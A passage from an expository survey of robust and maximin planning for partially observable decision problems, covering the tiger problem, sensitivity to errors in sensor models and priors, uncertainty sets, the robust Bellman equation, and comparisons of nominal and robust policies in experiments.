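They ran it on three standard problems. The first was the original tiger problem. In the second, an agent has to guess from a baby's crying whether the baby is hungry. In the third, RockSample, a robot uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks on a grid are worth sampling.

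| Problem | Largest δ for a 5% loss of value | Largest δ for a 25% loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |
| RockSample | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |

In the tiger problem, lowering the sensor's accuracy from 85% to 83.5% is enough to reduce the policy's value by a quarter. In RockSample, the same loss requires a deviation of 0.71, and no allowed deviation can reduce the policy's value by more than about 35%.

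These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast because they are relative to what the policy earns under the nominal model, and the tiger policy earns little compared with the 100 it can lose. The same is true of most problems with a catastrophic action.

The harm from a wrong sensor model also depends on the policy. In the original tiger problem, the task repeats after each door is opened and later rewards count for less, so listening has the added drawback of delay, and the best policy opens a door at a lead of two. In the two-door problem, the same drop in sensor accuracy to 83.5% would reduce the value of the lead-of-three rule by only about 8%. Waiting for the extra report sacrifices some value if the sensor model is right but gives protection if it is wrong.

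Kraske and colleagues found a similar effect in a factory example. One policy relies on an inspection machine that is 99% accurate, and another relies on a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts, but the second policy has to measure more than once to do so. The second policy tolerated much more measurement error than the first.

They also compared two kinds of adversary. One chooses a single wrong sensor model and keeps it, while the other can vary the errors with the history of the run. The second is at least as harmful, and a computer can find its worst choice much faster. The two gave almost identical limits for the tiger problem. This does not rule out the repeated-error sensor, though, because that sensor is wrong every time after one wrong report, which is a far larger deviation than any in the table.

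### Wrong starting beliefs

A good sensor can't fully protect an agent that starts from the wrong belief. Suppose the agent starts out 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, when either side is equally likely. Its prior counts for as much as two reports of "left", so it opens the door on the right after a single report of "left". Even with a sensor that is right 85% of the time and a correct model of that sensor, the agent meets the tiger 8.8% of the time, and its policy is worth −3.24.

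The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the tiger is on the left 97% of the time and the agent starts with a 50/50 belief, it still meets the tiger only 0.55% of the time and earns 5.16. With the right prior it would have earned 7.84, so it loses 2.68 to unnecessary listening.

A prior of exactly 0 on a state is the worst case, because no observation can raise it. The state's probability stays at 0 unless the transition model allows the agent to move into that state.

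Very small probabilities can cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the correct probability that the tiger is on the left is 1%, but the agent's estimate is 0.1%. The belief error is 0.009, which looks negligible. Then three reports of "left" arrive in a row, which happens about 1 time in 100. The correct probability rises to 65%, but the agent's rises only to 15%, so the error is now 0.49. Updating by Bayes' rule has made the error more than fifty times larger, just when the evidence began to point to danger.

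### Errors that build up over a long run

Episodes in the two-door problem are short. Over a longer run, an agent with a wrong model makes a new error at every update, which adds to whatever remains of the earlier ones. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, work out when the total error stays bounded. They study how to learn a reward function from people's preferences between runs, so they need to know how far a learned model can distort the beliefs along each run.

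Their bound depends on two measures of overlap. The first, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the present one at all, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same place. The second, κ_O, is the corresponding overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. For models of a certain standard form, the expected total-variation error after t steps is at most

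c × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)

The constant c is an upper bound on the new error that the wrong model adds at each step, and it grows in proportion to the errors in the model's parameters. In the bound, at most a fraction α of the earlier error survives each step, so if α is below 1, the total belief error never exceeds c/(1 − α). For example, κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5 give α = 0.5, so the error stays below 2c however long the run. With κ_P = κ_O = 0.6, α is 0.88 and the limit is about 8.3c.

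The agent therefore needs the state to change a lot at each step, so that old mistakes about it soon stop mattering. But the tiger never moves. While the agent listens, κ_P is 0, so α is at least 1 with any sensor and 3.1 with an 85% sensor, and the bound gives no guarantee. The same is true of any fixed hidden fact, such as a patient's blood type or a fault that was in a machine from the start.

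The belief error need not grow in such cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it is stronger than the condition earlier work needed when only the starting belief was wrong. They chose the stronger condition because a wrong model adds error at every step and a Bayes update can push two beliefs further apart.

They also prove a bound on the average error over a run of T steps, which holds with high probability and converges to 2c/(1 − α) as T grows. An average suits their purpose because a learner that adds up features over a whole run is affected by the total error, not its timing. The bound is less reassuring for an agent with a catastrophic action, because a single bad step may be the only one that matters.

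### Hidden contexts that look alike

In a latent MDP, the environment follows one of M possible MDPs, called contexts. The context is drawn at random at the start of each episode, stays fixed until the episode ends, and is hidden from the agent. The agent keeps a belief over the contexts and updates it by Bayes' rule after observing each reward and next state. The two-door problem is a latent MDP with one context for each location of the tiger.

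*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard it can be to learn good behaviour in such a setting. With S states, A actions and M contexts, some latent MDPs require on the order of (SA/M)^M episodes. The hard case resembles a combination lock: only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one context. A wrong sequence earns no reward and gives no hint of the correct one.

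The problem becomes manageable if someone reveals the context at the end of each episode, too late to use in that episode. The agent can then match its data to the right context, and its total shortfall relative to the best policy its planner could find grows only with the square root of the number of actions taken.

Without that help, the agent has to infer the context. Kwon and colleagues prove the same guarantee under three conditions:

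- Any two contexts differ clearly in every state and for every action. The separation is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of what the agent sees next.
- The episodes are long enough. The length they require grows with the inverse fourth power of the separation, so contexts half as far apart need episodes sixteen times as long.
- The agent starts with a fairly accurate model of each context. The error they allow shrinks roughly with the square of the separation.

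The last condition is very demanding as stated. With 15 states and a separation of 0.5 (the maximum is 2), the errors in the starting probabilities for each state and action can total at most about 0.0001. As with most such theorems, agents may well succeed with much larger errors.

Kwon and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters in simulations with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and episodes of 30 steps. Agents that started with a good model did as well as agents that learned the true context after each episode. Agents that started with a poor one settled on a wrong model and a worse policy. This happens because the agent uses its belief to decide which context each episode belongs to, then re-estimates each context from the episodes assigned to it. If it assigns episodes wrongly at first, the new estimates tend to confirm the mistake.

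Sometimes an episode is too short to identify the hidden context. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler problem with no states, where each action's reward probabilities depend on the hidden context. If the average rewards of the M contexts differ by γ, episodes with a length of order M²/γ² are enough to learn efficiently. The two-door problem has a similar inverse-square relationship. A 60% accurate sensor would need about 59 listens on average to bring the chance of choosing the wrong door below 1%, while a 55% accurate sensor, which has half the advantage over guessing, would need about 225.

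If episodes are shorter than that, or two contexts are almost the same, the agent may be unable to identify the context, but it can still learn the best way to act on the evidence it gets. The number of episodes this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions if there are few contexts or few steps per episode.

None of these guarantees helps much with a rare catastrophe. Imagine two contexts that are identical except that one action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in one of them. Every other action has a separation of 0, so the first condition fails, and taking those actions never changes the agent's belief about which context it is in. The dangerous action has a separation of only 0.002, and the agent would have to take it 1,000 times on average before the first disaster revealed the context. The two-door problem is easier because listening separates the contexts and reduces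 the reward by 1.

### Unlikely states that the tracker drops

In large problems, the agent often can't afford to compute the whole belief. A common shortcut is the particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of guesses at the state, called particles. At each step the filter does the following:

1. It moves each particle to a new state, chosen at random according to the transition probabilities.
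2. It weights each particle by the probability of the new observation in that state.
3. It picks a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights.

The share of particles in a state then approximates its probability. With 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will contain no particles about 90% of the time, and the agent will plan as though that state were impossible. This is a sensible way to save computation for most states, but it could be fatal if the state is an engine failure.

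In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001), the filter samples particles in proportion to a state's probability multiplied by its risk. If the failure has 1,000 times the risk of normal operation, about 91 of the 1,000 particles will represent it. The agent then divides each particle's weight by its risk to recover the correct probabilities. Without this correction, it would estimate a 9% chance of failure. The method devotes more computation to high-risk states without changing the agent's estimate of how likely they are.

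Thrun and colleagues quantify the risk of a state as the extra future cost of losing track of the agent's position when it is in that state. They calculate this with an MDP that has one additional variable, which records whether the tracker is working well. The agent takes the lowest-cost action if the tracker is working, and a mixture of a random action and the worst possible one if it isn't. At each step, the tracker has a small chance of losing the state or finding it again. The risk of a state is its cost when the tracker is lost minus its cost when the tracker is working.

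Thrun and colleagues tested a risk-sensitive particle filter on Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a home for elderly people. Pearl had to stay out of parts of the crowded dining room because its sensors detected obstacles only at a height of 34 centimetres, so it might have hurt someone. The filter had to recover Pearl's position after the robot had in effect been moved to an unknown place. A simple planner that used only the most likely position broke the safety boundaries 96.1 times on average with an ordinary particle filter and 57.4 times with the risk-sensitive one, which required practically the same amount of computation. Thrun and colleagues call this almost twice as safe, but the 40% reduction still leaves a great many violations.

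Their other test concerned a planetary rover with two wheel faults that produced very similar sensor readings. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter made practically none with 1,000. This result is weaker evidence, since the data came from a simulation and the researchers set the costs by hand. The method also works only if the model includes the fault, because a filter can't put particles in a state that the model does not contain.

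### Belief errors that do no harm

A belief error does not reduce an agent's reward unless it changes what the agent does. With an 80% accurate sensor, an agent that assumes 85% is overconfident at every step. But it opens at a lead of three, which is also the best rule for 80%, so knowing the sensor's true accuracy would not have increased its reward.

The direction of the error also matters. Kraske and colleagues simulated a rover that takes noisy readings of the sand's texture and grain size, then chooses between a short sandy corridor to its target and a longer safe route. When the sand was passable, worse readings made the rover take the longer route more often, which was a small loss because it still reached the target just as often. When the sand was impassable, worse readings led the rover into the corridor, where it got stuck.

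Errors can also disappear before they matter. In the original tiger problem, the tiger moves at random after the agent opens a door, so any mistake about its old position becomes irrelevant. More evidence can have the same effect even if the state never changes. If listening had no penalty, the agent could wait for a lead of six, and with a 70% sensor its chance of meeting the tiger would be 0.6%. It would still believe the chance was about 0.003%, but the error would reduce its expected reward by less than 1 point. The evidence has to arrive before the catastrophic action, because opening the wrong door reveals where the tiger is but also ends the episode.

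## How is a maximin policy computed?

### From data to an uncertainty set

To find the policy with the best worst case, a planner first needs a set of models that count as possible. The usual method is to put a margin around the estimated probabilities. For example, suppose a machine can run at full load or half load. In 200 recorded uses at full load, a sound machine stayed sound 190 times, became worn 10 times and was never wrecked beyond repair. The estimates are therefore 95% for sound, 5% for worn and 0 for wrecked.

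One kind of uncertainty set gives each probability its own interval. The standard 95% margin for a rate of 5% in 200 trials is about three percentage points, so the interval for "worn" runs from 2% to 8% and the one for "sound" from 92% to 98%. The upper limit for "wrecked" is 3/200, or 1.5%, by the rule of three, because the standard formula gives a margin of 0 for an event that has never happened. The set contains every combination of three probabilities that lie in these intervals and sum to 1.

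The set can also be a ball, which contains every distribution within some total distance of the estimate. A ball has only one parameter, its radius, but the same radius has to cover both common and rare outcomes. Formulas that hold for any probability, such as Hoeffding's inequality, give a margin of almost 10 percentage points for 200 trials. A ball of that size includes models in which one use in ten wrecks the machine, although at that rate the chance of 200 uses without a wreck is less than one in a billion.

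Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, focuses particularly on uncertainty sets in which each probability can rise to at most a fixed multiple of its estimate. This makes sense if errors tend to be proportional to the estimate. But any multiple of 0 is 0, so such a set gives no protection against a catastrophe that is missing from the data.

The margins also have to grow with the size of the problem. With 100 pairs of states and actions, each with its own 95% interval, about five intervals will miss the true value on average. To be 95% sure that all 100 are right at once, the agent can allow each a failure rate of only 0.05%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 7.6. The upper limit for a wreck then rises from 1.5% to 3.8% with the same data.

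### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose first that the agent can see the state. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that it can guarantee from state s, and let U(s, a) be the set of possible next-state distributions after action a. Then V satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′)]

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP. The minimum represents the choice of the adversary, usually called nature.

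The equation has V on both sides, so the agent solves it iteratively. It starts with any guess at V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess, repeating until the values barely change. This method, called robust value iteration, converges whenever γ is below 1. The maximin policy then takes the action that maximises the right-hand side in each state.

One update for the machine shows what the minimum does. Half load earns 5 and always leaves the machine sound. Full load earns 10 and has the uncertain outcomes above. The discount factor is 0.9, and the current guesses are 50 for sound, 30 for worn and −1,000 for wrecked. (Running at half load forever is worth exactly 50.)

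Half load is easy to evaluate, at 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50. For full load, the agent first has to find nature's choice:

1. Give each outcome the lowest probability in its interval. That is 92% for sound, 2% for worn and 0 for wrecked, which leaves 6% to distribute.
2. Give as much of the rest as possible to the worst outcome. Wrecked can take 1.5%.
3. Give what remains to the next worst. Worn takes 4.5%, which brings it to 6.5%.

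Full load is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.92 × 50 + 0.065 × 30 − 0.015 × 1,000), or 39.7. The maximin agent chooses half load, and its value for a sound machine stays at 50. A nominal agent uses the probabilities 95%, 5% and 0 instead, so it values full load at 54.1 and chooses it. If it repeats the update with the other two values unchanged, its value for a sound machine rises to about 78.

The possible wreck accounts for 14.2 points of the 14.4-point gap between 54.1 and 39.7, so the uncertainty about wear hardly matters. In a problem like this, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the upper limit on the probability of an unobserved event, and that limit deserves far more care than the rest of the set.

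### Why nature gets to choose separately

The update was quick because nature's choice for full load did not restrict its choices anywhere else. Researchers call this property rectangularity. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for every pair of state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

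Rectangularity lets the agent work on one state at a time. Without it, making one state worse might require making another better, so the agent would have to consider all the states together to find the worst model. Abate and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, which contain every mixture of their models. No known method therefore solves all such problems in time that grows polynomially with their size.

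The drawback of this convenience is that nature can combine probabilities that never occur together. Grand-Clément's example with a good state and a bad state shows how large the effect can be. Its two possible models differ only in which action leads to which state. With γ = 0.9, the agent can guarantee the following totals.

| What nature can do | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two models, once | 4.29 |
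| Pick one of the two models afresh at every visit to the start | 2.37 |
| Choose the outcome of each action separately | 0 |

The first row is the maximin value from the earlier comparison, where the agent learns the model from its first step. If nature can pick again at every visit, past observations are useless, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time. The robust Bellman equation for an s-rectangular set gives this middle value because it calculates future value from the current state alone, ignoring what the agent has learned. The last row corresponds to an (s, a)-rectangular set, where nature sends both actions to the bad state, although neither model does that.

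Rectangular sets can also waste data. For example, a robot has to drive down ten ramps and has driven down each one 500 times without a brake failure. If the failure rate is the same on every ramp, the robot has 5,000 trials without a failure, and the upper limit is 0.06% per ramp, or about 0.6% for the whole trip. A rectangular set with a separate interval for each ramp allows 0.6% per ramp, and the worst case is the maximum on all ten, for a total of 5.8%. The robot might therefore refuse a trip that is fairly safe according to its own records.

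Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so a plan that assumes the wind is always as bad as possible may be too cautious. Grand-Clément covers several compromises between full rectangularity and none, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, in which the true model can differ from the nominal one in only a limited number of states.

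### When the agent should toss a coin

The agent never needs to randomise when the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular and the states are visible. Each action then has its own worst-case distribution, which fixes its worst-case value, and the agent takes the action with the highest such value.

If the set is s-rectangular and convex, a table of actions is still enough, but some entries may have to be random choices between actions. Randomising helps when the same choice by nature is bad for one action and good for another. In the good-and-bad-state example, an agent that always takes the same action can end up with nothing, while one that tosses a coin at every visit gets 2.37 whatever nature does.

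Randomizing only works if nature must choose before the agent draws its action. Abate and colleagues explicitly assume that nature's choice can depend on the agent's probabilities but not on the action drawn. This assumption is reasonable for weather or machine wear, but much less so for an intruder who can watch the agent.

Randomizing is also a poor substitute for a safe fallback. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem cannot listen. If it always opens the same door, its worst case is −100. Tossing a coin to choose the door raises its worst-case expected reward to −45, because the tiger is behind only one of them. But walking away is worth 0, so the maximin agent walks away.

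### Ties among maximin policies

Several policies can have the same worst-case value, and the robust Bellman equation doesn't distinguish between them. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach a state with a reward. One action gets there with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the state, so every policy is a maximin policy, even though the second action is better whenever ξ is above 0.

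They therefore look for a best-effort policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and strictly better in at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that at least one maximin policy is always best-effort when the set is s-rectangular, and they find one as follows:

1. Compute all the maximin policies. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
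2. Among those, keep the policies with the highest value in their best-case model. If only one remains, it is best-effort.
3. If there is still a tie, compare how fast each policy's value rises as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and keep the fastest.
4. If that does not settle it, make the same comparison from the other end, and keep the policies whose value falls most slowly as the probabilities move away from the best case.

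The tie-break adds a modest amount of computation. Abate and colleagues tested it on slippery grids where the agent could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance that was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, took about 50 seconds to solve a grid of 10,000 states, and the tie-break added about 6 seconds. Without the tie-break, PRISM tended to return whichever of the two equal actions came first in the input. When the better action came second, PRISM chose it in only about a fifth of the states without the tie-break and in all of them with it.

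In a problem with a catastrophic action, ties are likely when the uncertainty set is so wide that every policy has the same disastrous worst case, and the agent then needs another criterion. Best effort is a weak one because two policies can each be better than the other in some models, and the method may then choose the one with the better best case even if it is worse in most models. It also breaks only exact ties. A policy whose worst-case value is 0.01 lower is still rejected, even if it is far better in nearly every model. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

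### When the state is hidden

A POMDP with a known model can be converted into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The conversion is less straightforward when the model is uncertain, because the same history leads to a different belief under each model, as with the 85% and 70% sensors in the two-door problem. The agent could keep one belief for every model, but a set of models defined by intervals contains infinitely many.

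Osogami solves this with a robust belief update. For its current belief and chosen action, the agent finds the probabilities in the uncertainty set that minimise its future value. When the observation arrives, it applies Bayes' rule with those probabilities. The robust Bellman equation is the same as before, except that beliefs replace states and the minimum is over both transition and observation probabilities.

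In the two-door problem, suppose the agent knows only that the accuracy lies between 75% and 90%. A less accurate sensor is always worse, so the worst case is 75%, and the agent updates its belief as if the accuracy were 75%. Its best rule is then to open a door at a lead of four, which guarantees 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the nominal rule of opening at a lead of three. If the accuracy is actually 85%, the maximin agent earns 4.19 instead of 5.16, so it gives up 0.97 to raise its worst case by 0.35. If the interval starts at 70%, no policy can guarantee more than 0, and the maximin agent walks away.

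Here nature makes the same choice at every step. In general, its choice depends on the belief and the action, so the robust belief may not be correct under any single model. The robust belief is used to choose actions against an adversarial nature, and an agent that reported it as its actual estimate of the state would usually be too pessimistic.

How much this matters depends on whether nature picks the probabilities once or can pick new ones at every step. If nature can pick new ones at every step, the agent learns nothing about the next step from the last one, and a robust belief update fits the problem. If nature picks once, the agent can learn which model it is in, as in the first row of the table for the good-and-bad-state example. A method that assumes the probabilities can change at every step rules out this learning. In most real problems the uncertain model is fixed. For example,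 a sensor's unknown accuracy does not change after every reading. Methods assume changing probabilities mainly because this makes the computation easier.

### Robust point-based value iteration

Osogami's method builds on the fact that the value function of an ordinary POMDP is convex in the belief. Any fixed plan has a value in each hidden state, and its value at a belief is the average of these, weighted by the belief. In the two-door problem, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b, opening the right door 110b − 100, and walking away 0. Each is a straight line in b. The agent takes the best plan at each belief, so its value function is the maximum of these lines and therefore convex.

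Osogami proves that the robust value function is also convex if the uncertainty set is convex. But the function may be curved, so describing it exactly can require infinitely many lines. Robust point-based value iteration avoids this by choosing a finite list of beliefs and keeping only the best line for each. To find a line, it solves an optimisation problem that combines the agent's choice of plan with nature's choice of probabilities. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, as they do for intervals, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

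The finite collection of lines never lies above the true robust value, so it gives the agent a valid guarantee, though it may be too low. Osogami also proves that exact robust value iteration converges as the horizon grows if rewards are discounted.

The test problem was Heaven and Hell, a small maze where one of two places holds a reward and the other a penalty ten times as large, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Osogami let the probability of a misleading observation differ from its nominal value by up to a constant factor. A version of the method that concentrates on the most useful beliefs found a robust policy in 24 seconds. This result is encouraging but shows little about larger problems, because the number of beliefs that matter tends to grow quickly with the number of states.

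### Doubting the belief itself

The methods so far place the uncertainty in the transition and observation probabilities. *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems* (Kim, 2016) places it directly in the agent's belief. The agent monitors a machine whose wear it cannot see, and after each noisy reading it must decide whether to keep the machine running or stop it for maintenance. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule with the nominal model, but allows for the result being wrong. Kim distinguishes positional ambiguity, where the current belief may be wrong, from transitional ambiguity, where the agent may also be wrong about how its belief will change with the next reading.

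At each step the agent chooses first. Nature then replaces both the belief and the predicted change with alternatives that hurt the agent. Instead of a hard limit on these alternatives, Kim charges nature a penalty for departing from the nominal model. The penalty is proportional to relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If P is the nominal distribution, Q is nature's alternative and θ is the price of departure, a well-known identity gives the result of nature's best choice:

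min over Q of [E_Q(V) + θ × relative entropy of Q from P] = −θ ln E_P[exp(−V/θ)]

The nominal distribution is the only one on the right-hand side, so the agent doesn't have to search for the worst alternative. The right-hand side also shows that the worst-case distribution is the nominal one with each outcome's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with how bad the outcome is.

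The effect on a catastrophic action is large. An agent about to open a door at a lead of three believes that the chance of meeting the tiger is 0.55%, so opening the door is worth 9.4 under the nominal model.

| Price of departure θ | Nature's chance of the tiger | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | 8.9 |
| 20 | 57% | −6.9 |

With θ = 100 the agent barely changes its valuation, and with θ = 20 it treats the tiger as more likely than not. The data don't determine θ, so someone has to choose it, and when losses are large the decision can depend on that choice.

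Kim's results describe the shape of the best policy more than how to compute it. The robust value is convex in the belief, as in Osogami's problem. Preventive maintenance remains worthwhile however much the agent distrusts its model. For a machine with two states, healthy and failed, the best robust policy is a threshold rule in which the agent stops the machine once the believed probability of failure exceeds a certain level. An operator can follow such a rule without solving anything, and Kim applies it to a case from the mining industry. With more states, the beliefs at which the agent should stop may form an irregular region, unless a further condition limits nature's choices.

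### A short list of possible models

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from disagreement between a few experts. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Nature picks one at the start and cannot change it, so the agent can learn which one it faces.

The main idea is to treat the identity of the model as part of the hidden state. This turns the set of POMDPs into one larger POMDP in which only the starting belief over the models is uncertain. An ordinary POMDP solver produces a collection of plans and each plan's value in each model. A linear program then finds the starting belief at which the best plan is worth least, and a companion program finds the maximin policy, which is a random mix of the plans.

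In the good-and-bad-state example, the two sensible plans are to try action 1 first or action 2 first, switching to the other action if the first try fails. The first program finds Wald's least favourable weights, which are 50/50, and the second finds the coin toss between the plans that guarantees 4.29.

Bovy and colleagues prove that the mix is optimal if the solver's values are exact. For larger problems, they alternate between an approximate solver and the linear program. They start the solver at nature's current worst belief in each round, and they stop when the upper and lower bounds on the value at that belief are close enough. The times below are for versions of RockSample, the rock-sampling problem, with one good rock near the robot's starting position.

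| States | Two environments | Three environments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 seconds | 115 seconds |
| 33 | 131 seconds | 788 seconds |
| 73 | 640 seconds | 2,556 seconds |
| 99 | 1,281 seconds | not solved in an hour |

The main obstacle is the number of environments. On one small grid, solving the robust problem took twice as long as solving the separate POMDPs one by one with two environments, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. In a second, harder test, based on experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird, the method did not finish within an hour in any of the three versions tested with three experts and four states.

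Bovy and colleagues warn that if one expert uses larger numbers for rewards than the others, the policy may be biased towards that expert's model. In a problem with a catastrophic action, the experts therefore have to agree on how bad the catastrophe is before anyone computes a worst case over their models. Otherwise the expert who assigns it the largest loss may alone decide the policy.

### Very long lists and continuous ranges

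A few uncertain features can combine into an enormous number of models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the true model belongs to a finite set and does not change, but it looks for a good finite-state controller instead of the optimal policy. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes, whose action depends on the current node and the latest observation.

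The method alternates between two steps. First, a verification program finds the model in which the current controller does worst. The program groups models in which an action has the same effect, so it doesn't have to check each model separately. Then the method adjusts the controller's probabilities slightly to improve its value in that worst model. Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so the worst-case value can fall from one round to the next. The method therefore keeps the best controller it has found.

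One of their small examples resembles a problem with a catastrophic action. An agent has to cross a grid without seeing its own position, and an obstacle with a penalty of 100 is in one of three places. A controller designed for any one of these places hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in at least one of the other places. The robust controller has only two memory nodes, which it uses to work out where the obstacle is. Its worst-case value corresponds to a probability of at most 2% of hitting the obstacle once.

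The largest test had about 131,000 models with 737 states each, and the method had an hour to find a controller. Four simpler methods that trained on a sample of ten models reached at most 64% of the worst-case value that the method achieved with all the models. When the method trained on the same ten models, it reached 91% of that value, so most of its advantage came from how it trained and a smaller part from having all the models.

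The guarantee gives the controller's exact worst-case value, but not how much better another controller would be. In another test, with 1,600 models in the set, training on ten of them gave a worst-case value 23% better than training on all of them.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, apply a similar idea to intervals, which contain infinitely many models. Their framework also alternates between finding a controller for one POMDP and finding a POMDP in the set that is bad for that controller. To find controllers, they train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, to imitate a quick approximate solution of the current POMDP. They then group the network's memory states into a small number of nodes, because they can calculate the worst-case value of a controller with finitely many nodes but can only estimate the value of a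 neural network from simulations.

The calculation treats each pair of hidden state and memory node as a visible state and applies the robust Bellman equation to the pairs. This allows the worst-case probabilities to differ between memory nodes, so the result is a conservative bound on performance when the probabilities must be the same at every node. The framework converges to a local optimum if each new controller is better than the last and each new POMDP is the true worst case. The neural-network version does not guarantee that its controllers improve.

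The new method was tested on four problems with up to about 13,000 states. In one, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder when the probability that the pilot responds could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method based on convex optimisation. Even an agent that sees the state can't guarantee a cost below 94.2, so the median result on this problem is within about 10% of the optimum, although the exact optimum is unknown. The earlier method did better on one of the other problems when it used a small memory, but worse on all four when it had as much memory as the new method.

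### Robust planning as a game

One can also treat nature as an actual player. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) turns a robust POMDP into a game between the agent and nature, each of whom may see only part of the state. After the agent acts, the game moves to an extra state where nature chooses a corner of the uncertainty set for the original state and the agent's action. Nature can produce any distribution in the set by choosing at random between corners, so it has exactly the same power as in the robust POMDP. The uncertainty set must be (s, a)-rectangular with finitely many corners, and nature can choose again at every step.

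Earlier work translated robust POMDPs into games for problems with rewards. Latha and colleagues do the same for logical goals, such as reaching a target or never entering a bad state. They also prove the reverse, that any such game can be translated into a robust POMDP. The size of the translated problem is proportional to that of the original. Results about one kind of problem therefore apply to the other, including results about what no algorithm can do.

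One goal that bears directly on catastrophes is never to enter a bad state. If the agent and its adversary both see the state, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether the agent has a policy that is certain to avoid the bad state forever. If the state is hidden, answering the same question can take time exponential in the size of the model. An engineer would more often ask whether the agent can avoid the bad state with at least some given probability, such as 99.9%. For hidden states and an unlimited horizon, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

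Planning over an unlimited horizon is undecidable even for a POMDP with a known model, as Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, so hidden states cause this difficulty even without a hostile nature. Methods for larger problems therefore compute a controller of limited size. An engineer can calculate a bound on that controller's worst case and decide whether it is good enough without knowing whether a better controller exists.

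## How do nominal and robust policies compare in experiments?

Experiments can show how much a maximin policy improves on the nominal policy's worst case and how much reward it gives up if the nominal model is right.

### A machine and a patient

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) compares nominal and robust policies on two small problems with visible states. In the first, a machine wears out in eight stages, and at each step the owner either repairs it or does nothing. The reward is 20 per step until the machine reaches the last stage, where it is 0. A step of normal repair has a reward of 18, and a step of long repair 10. In the second problem, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug for a patient who may die. Each period the patient is alive has a reward of 10 on a low dose, 8 on a medium dose and 6 on a high dose, because heavier treatment is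 more invasive. Death is permanent and has a reward of 0.

Goyal and Grand-Clement tried two uncertainty sets, both of which let each transition probability differ from its nominal value by up to a fixed limit. With separate errors (an s-rectangular set), the probabilities in each state vary independently of those in other states. With linked errors, the model builds all its transition probabilities from a few underlying distributions, and those distributions vary, so an error in one state usually comes with errors in others.

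The rewards are scaled so that the nominal policy is worth 100 under the nominal model. If each probability can change by up to 7 percentage points, the worst-case value of the nominal policy for the machine falls to 92.21 with linked errors and 88.56 with separate ones. The table gives the results for a limit of 9 points.

| Problem and type of error | Nominal policy, worst case | Maximin policy, nominal model | Maximin policy, worst case |
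|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, linked | 90.04 | 100 | 90.04 |
| Machine, separate | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 |
| Patient, linked | 35.63 | 92.92 | 36.56 |
| Patient, separate | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 |

For the machine, the possible loss is moderate and maximin makes little difference. With linked errors, the maximin policy is identical to the nominal one. With separate errors, the agent gives up 2.19 under the nominal model to raise its worst case by 1.16.

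For the patient, the nominal policy can lose about two thirds of its value, and the maximin policies recover very little of that. A rough calculation suggests why. With a discount factor of 0.95, a patient who never dies is worth 20 times the reward for one period. An extra 9% chance of death in every period reduces this to 7.4 times, or 37% of the original value, which is close to the 35.63 in the table. The same calculation for a limit of 5 points gives 51%, and the actual figure with linked errors was 50.26. So most of the loss apparently comes from a higher chance of death in every period, which no choice of dose can undo.

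### Adversarial errors and random errors

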